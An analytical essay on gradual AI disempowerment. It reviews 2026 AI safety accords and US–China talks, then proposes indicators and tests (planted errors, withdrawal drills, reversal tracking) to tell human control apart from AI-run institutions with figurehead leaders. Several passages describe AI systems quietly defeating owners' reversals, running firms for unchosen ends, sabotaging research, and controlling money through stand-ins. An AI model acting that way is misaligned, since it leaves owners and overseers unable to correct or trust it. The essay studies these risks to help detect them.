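| Anthropic's revised safety policy (February) | No, Anthropic can rewrite it | Partly, from its published risk reports | Lower than under the old policy |
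| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI (September) | No | Yes, as far as the evaluators can publish | Some loss of secrecy |
| White House accord (September) | No | Partly, through auditors the companies hire | Staff and audit fees |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | No known penalties | Each side decides what to disclose | Little |
| US–China understanding on military AI (November) | No known penalties | No known inspections | Unclear |

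Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The game predicts this change, since a company that is alone in promising restraint gets 0 while its rivals get 5. Anthropic and OpenAI did pause some training later in the year, but they did so after incidents of their own, not under a joint agreement.

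A public letter calling for a slower pace, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July, but signing it bound nobody and gave no one any right to inspect. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the industry's pace and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others.

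Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. His reply may matter more than the two endorsements, because one large company that carries on can put all the others at a disadvantage if they slow down.

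The promise about evaluators is still the year's most useful, because good inspection would reduce *k*, the time before rivals notice cheating. How much it helps will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish, which was a problem with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Amodei also proposed a common pace for the industry, the part of his proposal that would slow anyone down. It had no agreed terms, so nobody could tell whether OpenAI kept to it when it launched a new flagship in November.

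Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.) According to Crowell & Moring, the one-page accord says companies are to have four layers of protection: internal controls on their models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees both. None of these layers requires a company to slow down or to reserve any decision for a person.

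The accord is voluntary, and its text says only that turning the promises into law may make sense "over time". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the government was considering giving it legal force. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles. A law would change the companies' incentives more than the accord does, because the government could fine companies that ignored it.

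The companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committees review their compliance by then. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, and a company that misses one will at least have to explain why.

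A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells AI audits and stands to gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. California passed laws in the autumn creating a process for validating AI auditors.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

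Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the leaders met again that month in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

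An incident channel can prevent a war that neither side wants, for example after one country's AI system breaks into the other's power grid by mistake. It does little against deliberate cheating, because a government that trained a forbidden model would not report it. Shared testing methods could help more in the long run, because two countries that measure dangerous capabilities the same way have a better chance of agreeing on a limit.

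After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described goes well beyond the statement on nuclear weapons that Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024.

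It is less clear what the two governments must do. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major ones, and the narrower wording could exclude most of an army's daily decisions. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called in general terms for AI to remain "under human control". Neither report mentions inspections. The word "involved" could describe an officer who studies a target for an hour or one who presses a button every 20 seconds.

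Both sides showed that week how little they were prepared to give up. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that could control or restrain AI and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). One would also expect this request from the side that benefits more if the leader slows down.

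By early December, no government or company had accepted a shared limit that would mean giving up an advantage over its rivals. This counts against the claim that coordination is easy. But most of these leaders currently expect AI to make them stronger, and they were bargaining over accidents, cyberattacks and national advantage. Davidson's prediction about what they would do once they saw themselves losing power has not been tested. The talks did produce regular meetings between the two governments, which are useful in a repeated game even when the first few produce little. The leaders planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

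### Whether slow change leaves time

Leaders might not have to agree now. Davidson compares gradual disempowerment with a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI, where the danger may become obvious only when it is too late, and powerful people or AI systems will fight anyone who tries to stop it. If people lose influence gradually, they will have years to watch it happen and will understand it far better than anyone can today. They could also use more capable AI to find a solution. Davidson concludes that much of the work on the problem can wait.

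Waiting brings better information, but it can also make stopping more expensive. Suppose that returning important decisions to people would cost a country 1 per cent of its income today, and that this cost doubles every two years as staff retire and firms build their operations around AI. After ten years it would be 32 per cent. The government would then know much more about the danger, but might no longer be able to afford to stop.

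Critics of Davidson's view compare the problem to climate change, where scientists have published detailed warnings for decades and governments have done less than those warnings call for. One person who expects elites to keep control asked in reply why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. Governments do cooperate on many things, but they find it harder when they must make sacrifices now for later benefits that a country would share even if it did nothing.

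Time helps most if somebody uses it to preserve the ability to stop using AI. A government could require hospitals and power companies to hold yearly drills in working without it. Stopping would then become harder more slowly while the government waited for better evidence. Few companies would pay for such drills unless their rivals had to as well.

### Whether the public would step in

Ordinary citizens could also interrupt the process. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, economic losses weaken citizens politically, which leads to further economic losses. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they leave out feedback in the other direction, in which people see what is happening, get angry and organise.

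He compares this to a run on a bank. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Predictions about AI can also change what happens, but a warning may prevent the outcome it describes. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. The change may come before the breakthrough or instead of it.

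Jedlička has many historical examples of resistance to draw on. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. People have already resisted AI through hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, in which writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

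He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and China's Communist Party has tight control of its economy, so a loss of influence in one place need not spread everywhere. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global, but it is weaker if competition between countries puts the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

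The argument has limits, some of which Jedlička accepts. The Luddites and the Swing rioters did not stop mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but expect governments with AI-equipped security forces to contain it. Jedlička says a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

The timing of public resistance probably matters more than how angry people are. Strikers will have much less power once AI can do their jobs, so resistance is strongest early in the transition and weakens as the harm becomes easier to see.

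### Whose power a backlash would protect

A successful backlash could help citizens, elites or both, depending on what people demanded.

Suppose voters won a law requiring a trained person to make certain decisions in hospitals, courts and large companies. Citizens would keep jobs that institutions need, and with them some ability to refuse to cooperate. Executives would keep staff who could tell them when an AI system was wrong. The law would also apply to every domestic competitor at once, binding companies to limits they could not agree on by themselves. Elites who feared losing control to AI would have good reason to support it.

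If voters demanded money instead, a generous payment to everyone who lost a job might end the protests, but the recipients would still have no labour to withhold. Elites would keep whatever control they had and remain as exposed to their own AI systems as before. If people demanded that the government take over the AI companies, owners would lose their power to rulers.

Public resistance could speed up delegation to AI. A frightened government might make its own position worse by responding to unrest with more AI surveillance and automated police, because it would come to depend on those systems sooner.

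A backlash may also force a democracy to slow down when its rival's citizens have no such influence over their government. The democracy's leaders could use this in negotiations, since a president's promise not to race is more believable if she can show that her voters won't let her. But if the rival carries on anyway, she will come under pressure to ignore her voters.

### What money can do to the response

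Companies will try to influence how the public reacts. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" of AI companies, investors, researchers and government agencies that can use its power to influence legislators. He also expects many people whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry to become "AI-loyalists" who would defend it against its opponents.

The industry has an advantage in fighting a rule even when most people would benefit from it. Suppose a restriction costs six companies $5 billion a year each and is worth $200 a year to each of 300 million people. The public gains $60 billion and the companies lose $30 billion. But each company has $5 billion a year at stake, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists and pay for advertising, while no citizen would rationally spend more than $200 a year on the fight. Unions and political parties exist partly to overcome this difference, though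 unions lose members and money if workers lose their jobs.

AI companies are still subject to the law despite their influence. Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general, federal regulators and legislators are investigating them more aggressively as public opinion grows more negative. Some states have passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois requires safety audits. Wealth can delay and weaken such rules, but it has not prevented all of them.

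If companies defeat the rules, their owners gain power over citizens and keep more of their profits, but they also lose the simplest way to make their rivals slow down. An owner who lobbied against every limit on AI and later decided that her own company had gone too far would have to stop without any rule making her rivals stop too.

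## What evidence would tell the outcomes apart

An owner could decide that her company had gone too far only if she noticed what it was doing, and its accounts would be little help. Profits may rise because AI systems serve her well, but they may also rise while the systems run the company for ends she never chose. To tell these cases apart, she needs observations that are more likely in one than in the other. So does anyone who wants to know whether power is concentrating in a few people, passing to AI-run institutions with human figureheads, or staying with the public.

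### Evidence that fits more than one outcome

If AI takes over most work, workers' share of national income should fall, whoever ends up with the power. If it drops from 60 to 30 per cent, capital receives 70 per cent whether owners decide how to spend the money or leave that to their AI systems. Chan and colleagues propose tracking a similar figure for AI companies, the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing. A rise could mean that machines were replacing researchers, but it would not show who was choosing the research.

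The amount of AI-written code has the same weakness. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost control, and that many would welcome the help. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index doesn't show whether people have lost control either. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person must supervise and approve work that Claude "leads", but doesn't have to understand it.

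We would expect citizens to grow weaker in two of the three outcomes. A government that no longer needs its citizens' labour or taxes can ignore their strikes, whether a president or her AI systems are in charge. Signs that citizens are growing weaker therefore count against the outcome where people keep broad influence, but they don't show whether the president or her AI systems hold power.

Researchers also can't rely on how satisfied leaders are. 80,000 Hours expects the first leaders who adopt AI to succeed, which encourages their competitors to copy them. A chief executive who is starting to lose control might therefore be as pleased with her AI systems as one who is gaining power.

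Researchers could give humanity a single score for its influence, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses such a scale as shorthand, but warns that the score doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. A score of 0.3 might describe a world where everyone has a little influence or one where twenty people have all the influence that humans still hold.

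### Six better indicators

The outcomes differ more clearly on the following points.

| Indicator | Power concentrates in a few people | AI-run institutions have human figureheads | People keep broad influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people overrule AI, and whether the reversal holds | Leaders' reversals hold, but other people's often fail | Reversals are rare, or the old policy soon returns | Reversals by leaders, courts and voters hold |
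| How long principals take to learn what AI did | Short for leaders, long for the public | Long for everyone | Short for leaders and public bodies |
| Time and cost of running without the system | Leaders can bear it | Nobody can bear it | Bearable, and public bodies can require it |
| Share of surplus spent on ends that some person chose | High, but few people choose | Falls over time | High, and many people choose |
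| Assets that AI controls without a human beneficiary | Close to zero | May grow as a share of all assets | Close to zero |
| Whether agreements among elites change behaviour | They do if leaders want them to | Leaders sign, but their organisations carry on | They do, and the public can change the terms |

Researchers would have to test both whether leaders are in control and whether other people can influence decisions. A chief executive may be firmly in control whether or not the public has any influence, so they would also need to see what happens when a court or a group of employees tries to reverse a decision. Evidence from ordinary citizens alone would not show whether leaders still have power, because a citizen might see no difference between a powerful president and a figurehead.

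| Indicator | How to measure it | Who holds the data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling | Log each reversal and check whether it still stands 90 days later | Companies, ministries and their auditors | People may overrule only trivial decisions |
| Time to learn | Count the hours until a responsible person can explain what the system did | AI developers, incident investigators | Nobody can count events that remain undiscovered |
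| Running without AI | Withdraw the system in a drill and record delays, errors and costs | Operators, regulators, insurers | Staff may prepare specially for the drill |
| Spending | Trace a random sample of spending to a person who could have chosen otherwise | Finance departments, tax offices | A patient owner and a runaway firm both reinvest |
| AI-controlled assets | Look for a person who can withdraw the money and benefit from it | Banks, company registers, cryptocurrency exchanges | A paid stand-in may pose as the beneficiary |
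| Agreements | Compare what the parties do with what they had planned before signing | Companies, governments, inspectors | Leaders may promise only what they had already planned |

It is easy to underestimate how long incidents take to discover. Suppose AI agents cause ten incidents in a month, and staff discover five within a week and the other five only after two years. A report written after six months would count only the first five and put the average delay at less than a week. Investigators need to keep updating the figures for old months as they discover more incidents.

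Spending is hard to interpret because investment can serve a person's ends many years later. Suppose the furniture company has a surplus of $10 million. The owner gives $3 million to a museum, and the AI system puts $7 million into new factories. If she can take the $7 million out whenever she likes, the whole surplus may serve her. But if the system finds a good reason to reinvest it every year, she may die without spending it. She could test her control over the money by ordering the system to send $500,000 to a cause with no business purpose, then checking whether it arrives in full and on time.

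A failed agreement is also ambiguous evidence, because leaders may have kept full control and simply preferred to race. Better evidence that leaders had lost control would be that their own organisations did not carry out an order to slow down that the leaders wanted to enforce. Researchers would need to know what the leaders had privately ordered, which governments keep secret.

### Why a low rate of overruling proves little

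If people overrule only bad proposals, the rate of overruling is

share of proposals that are bad × chance that a person stops a bad one

If an AI system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its owner stops every mistake, the owner overrules it in 1 per cent of decisions. The rate is the same if the system is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the owner stops only one mistake in twenty. The override rate alone therefore can't distinguish an owner who gets excellent advice from one who has lost control.

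A high rate of overruling can mislead too. A minister might overrule her system every day by rewriting the opening of each memo, but she controls very little if she never changes the recommendations. Another minister might overrule good advice because she dislikes it, which would show that she had power but not that she used it well.

AI companies have begun to publish how often people step in while AI agents work. Bodkin and colleagues consider this the closest published figure to a measure of understanding, but a researcher may step in because she understands the code or only because the program failed. They add that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level for any of these figures at which it would limit its work.

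The figures may become harder to interpret as people stop reviewing ordinary cases. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while a person reviews only exceptions. Bodkin and colleagues quote him as placing Anthropic one step below this stage and "pushing toward" it. If software chooses which exceptions the person sees, a short list could mean either that little went wrong or that the software missed most of the problems.

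### Tests that separate good advice from lost control

A tester can slip bad proposals in among the real ones to see whether the person in charge stops them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this as a way to reveal rubber-stamping. Airports similarly test screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures they check. The planted proposals should vary in difficulty, because a manager who notices an order for ten thousand unneeded hinges may still miss a slightly worse grade of timber. The tester must also be able to cancel any planted order that the manager approves.

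According to a reply to the post, such tests mostly find the failures that testers expect. An overseer may also spot an error but do nothing because she fears liability, or act too slowly to prevent the harm. Testers could catch some of these cases by recording the time until the bad order stops rather than the time until somebody flags it.

Chan and colleagues propose a related experiment for AI companies, in which testers tell an AI system to sabotage research and count how many attempts the company's oversight catches. This measures how well the company detects sabotage, but not whether AI systems would attempt it without being told to. To prevent real damage, testers would have to run the experiment in an isolated copy of the company's systems, where people and AI might behave differently.

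Independent review, in which experts working without the AI system check a random sample of real decisions, can find errors that no tester thought of. Random selection matters because managers usually send difficult cases for review. If reviewed code has faults in 6 per cent of changes and unreviewed code in 3 per cent, review may look harmful when the reviewed changes were simply harder. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the faults in AI-generated work under different levels of oversight. This comparison would be much more reliable if companies assigned the levels at random.

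The experts should also check one another. If two experienced buyers disagree on a tenth of all orders, an AI system that disagrees with each of them about as often may be no worse than a colleague. The owner needs to write down what she wants before the experts start, or they will judge the orders by their own taste.

In a withdrawal drill, a company switches off its AI system for a set period and records what its staff can still do. Starting with one department for an afternoon would be sensible, especially in a hospital. Switching to another supplier's AI is a different test. An owner who passes it can replace a bad system, which is a real form of control, but she still cannot run her company without AI.

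These tests are harder to run on a head of government. Nobody should plant a false missile alarm in a real warning system, so a president would have to take the test in an exercise, knowing that no missiles were coming. Her staff could more safely plant errors in routine briefings, as long as she had agreed beforehand and someone corrected the errors before she acted.

### The tests at two furniture companies

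All the numbers in this example are invented. Two furniture companies each place 1,300 orders a quarter, or 100 a week, and both owners overrule 1 per cent of them. Each company then plants 60 errors, has independent buyers review 200 real orders and switches its AI system off for a week.

| Measurement | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Real orders overruled | 13 of 1,300 | 13 of 1,300 |
| Planted errors caught | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
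| Real orders that independent buyers judged bad | 2 of 200 (1%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Estimated bad orders in the quarter | 13 | 156 |
| Bad orders the owner should catch at her measured rate | About 12 | About 16 |
| Reversals that still stood after 90 days | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Orders that staff placed in a week without AI | 85 | 20 |

At each company, the owner overruled 13 orders, which is close to the number she should have caught, so the planted errors were probably about as hard to spot as real ones. Company A has a good system and an alert owner. Company B's owner misses about 140 bad orders a quarter, though the samples are small and the true number missed there could easily be anywhere from about 85 to 210. Company A's owner is unlikely to miss more than about ten.

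Each of the six failed reversals at Company B needs to be checked. If the system cancelled an order for cheap glue and bought the same glue from another supplier a month later, it followed the owner's instruction but defeated the purpose of it. If the owner had changed her mind about the glue, the reversal didn't fail.

Company B's owner has lost most of her real authority over purchasing, perhaps only temporarily. She should get six months and a reasonable budget to try to regain it, and then take the tests again. If she hires two experienced buyers and catches 60 per cent of planted errors, the loss was temporary. If she can't find any buyers to hire, or her changes have no effect on what the company orders, she looks much more like a figurehead.

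Company A's result shows that its owner is in control, but not whether its workers or customers have any influence, so it is consistent with both power concentration and a society where people in general keep their power.

### Measures that researchers have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each system they discuss. For the economy, these include the share of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking how much popular content AI creates and how common close relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can understand them, and whether democratic processes still affect what governments do.

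Most of these measures would change in the same direction whether elites gained power or lost it. Unsupervised spending is better evidence, but an owner may willingly let a loyal system spend money on her behalf. Kulveit and colleagues recognise the problem and want further research on how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and on the thresholds beyond which the loss of influence becomes critical.

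*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that such changes may be too subtle for armed forces to notice before they have given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and for studies that follow the same systems over time. A single inspection might find that officers approve 98 per cent of an AI system's recommendations, while repeated tests could show whether the share of planted errors they catch had fallen from 80 to 30 per cent over five years. *I started with a workplace question*, another forum post, also calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people retain.

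Chan and colleagues offer fourteen measures for AI companies, several of which would help tell the outcomes apart. After every major decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, a company could survey its staff about what AI contributed and how closely people checked it. It could also keep a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Comparing the list from year to year would show which vetoes people had given up, although a veto they formally keep may no longer work.

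Chan and colleagues' main idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. If a laboratory's work needs 1,000 hours of review a month and gets 400, the gap is 600 hours. If the laboratory's output then grows until it needs 1,600 hours, the gap doubles to 1,200, even though it still gets 400 hours of review. Because it is hard to decide how much oversight a piece of work needs, they concentrate on changes in that need rather than its absolute level.

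Companies may not want to publish some of these figures. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They see surveys of high-stakes decisions and counts of AI attempts to subvert research as promising candidates for this reporting. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets, but it would also hide a single company whose leaders had lost control.

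Power can also be measured mathematically, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several such measures against four requirements. A good measure should not assume which goals are likely, and it should count a person's steering but not her luck. Its values of zero and one should each have a clear meaning, and it should be usable in an index of how much control she has lost.

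One candidate measure of power, called POWER, is the best result a person could expect on average across many possible goals. It fails because someone can score highly without controlling anything. An owner who receives dividends whatever she does has high POWER, even though she is roughly a rich figurehead.

Another candidate measure, called empowerment, is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. An owner who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. This reflects her ability to steer events, but the eight outcomes might be paint colours for a factory she wants to close. Empowerment does not account for what she values, so it cannot show how much she has lost by her own standards.

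She also needs to know what her actions will do. The forum post on measurement gives the example of an AI system that hands a person a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. That person could change almost anything but would have little real power. Researchers could test whether a company's owner knows this by asking her to predict the effects of an instruction before she gives it.

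### What 1.5 million conversations showed

Sharma and colleagues describe their study of Claude conversations as the first large-scale study of disempowerment in everyday AI use. They looked for harm to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions, which together they call "situational" disempowerment. This definition leaves out a person's wealth and freedom, so a well-informed prisoner who acts on his own values can be more empowered than a deluded millionaire.

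The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A smaller Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, a generous standard that counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

The researchers rated the potential for harm and also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a conspiracy theory Claude had confirmed or who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

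| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, or about 720 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 270 |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations on relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, on health or on society and culture | About 5% each |
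| The same, on software development | Below 1% |

Sharma and colleagues found no signs of actual harm to users' value judgements, but they regard their figures for actual harm as likely minimums because users may not notice such harm or may never mention it to Claude.

The rise in potential harm up to late 2025 appears in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. It was sharpest around June 2025 and also occurred within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of it. But people who rate conversations may differ from other users, and the mix of people who rate them may have changed over the year.

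Users rated conversations positively more often than average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, but much less often when there were signs that they had acted against their values. People usually know when they regret a message, but not when they believe something false. A survey that asked ministers whether their AI advisers had misled them could therefore miss the most serious cases.

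The study is about consumers, not elites, and it doesn't measure who controls firms and governments or whether anyone could reverse an AI system's decision. It also treats each conversation separately, but a minister might come to depend on an AI system over hundreds of conversations. Elites may be easier to mislead than consumers because subordinates rarely correct them, or harder to mislead because they have other advisers and more at stake.

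Repeating the study with elites would yield too few severe cases, because at a rate of 0.076 per cent, 1,000 conversations with ministers would contain fewer than one on average. An experiment would work better. Researchers could randomly assign senior officials to be briefed by an AI system or a human adviser, record their views before and after, and have outside experts judge the officials' decisions.

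### Which indicators have data today

Only some of the six indicators have useful public data. For the overruling indicator, open-source projects record who reviews each change, and AI companies have released some figures on how often people step in. These records cover software far better than boardrooms or ministries, and none shows whether a leader's reversal of an AI decision lasts.

Incident reports can be used to measure how long leaders take to learn what happened, as with OpenAI's delayed discovery of what its agents had done in 2026. The dates in these reports are fairly exact, but the reports cover only incidents that someone found and disclosed.

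There is much less evidence on how organizations would run without AI. The study by He and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what one software firm would lose without its AI tools, but the firm did not switch them off to check. Companies could provide better evidence by publishing what their staff managed to do during ordinary power cuts and service failures.

No public dataset appears to show whether a company's surplus goes to purposes that a person chose, or to count the assets that AI controls without a human beneficiary. The law does not let AI systems own property, so official records would show no AI owners even if a few systems controlled money through a stand-in. The texts or summaries of the 2026 agreements are public, but no company or government has yet accepted a shared limit that would show whether leaders can restrain their organisations.

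### How far evidence should change someone's mind

Davidson's rough guess, for a world where researchers have solved alignment, gives odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of power concentration over everyone losing power. Someone who starts from these odds can update them with a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is in one case than in the other

Suppose researchers test whether a leader's reversal of an AI decision holds. They expect the reversal to fail 60 per cent of the time if power is passing to AI, but only 20 per cent of the time if power is concentrating in a few people. A failure is three times as likely in the first case, so it would reduce odds of 10 to 1 in favour of concentration to 10 to 3.

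Two more independent observations of the same strength change the odds to 10 to 9 and then 10 to 27. Three fairly weak pieces of evidence have therefore raised the chance that power is passing to AI to 27 ÷ 37, or about 73 per cent, making the initially unlikely outcome the more likely of the two.

A reversal that holds should move the odds the other way. With the same numbers, a reversal holds 80 per cent of the time if power is concentrating and 40 per cent of the time if it is passing to AI, so one success doubles the odds in favour of concentration, from 10 to 1 up to 20 to 1. A researcher who reported only the failures would mislead anyone using this rule.

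The 73 per cent also leaves out the possibility that people keep broad influence. A reader who still gave that a 40 per cent chance after seeing the same evidence would give power passing to AI about a 44 per cent chance, which is 73 per cent of the 60 per cent left for the other two outcomes.

Observations are seldom independent. Suppose a company dismisses all its human buyers, and its owner then overrules fewer orders, takes longer to learn about mistakes and fails a withdrawal drill. The dismissals explain all three changes, so the changes aren't three separate pieces of evidence. An owner who still held power might also have dismissed the buyers to save money.

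| How the three observations are related | Odds, power concentration to power passing to AI | Chance that power is passing to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each three times likelier if power is passing to AI | 10 to 27 | 73% |
| Partly overlapping, so the later two add factors of only 1.5 and 1.2 | 10 to 5.4 | 35% |
| The same fact reported three times | 10 to 3 | 23% |

Observations can also share a bias because of how people collect or rate them. One auditor may make the same mistake at every company, and companies that volunteer for tests may be unusually well run. If an AI model rates the evidence, any bias it has will affect every rating.

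Researchers can reduce the overlap by using different sites and research teams. A withdrawal drill at a bank in one country and a spending study at a manufacturer in another, run by different teams, have fewer causes in common than three measurements at the same firm. But if the bank and the manufacturer rely on the same AI model, a fault in that model could still produce both results.
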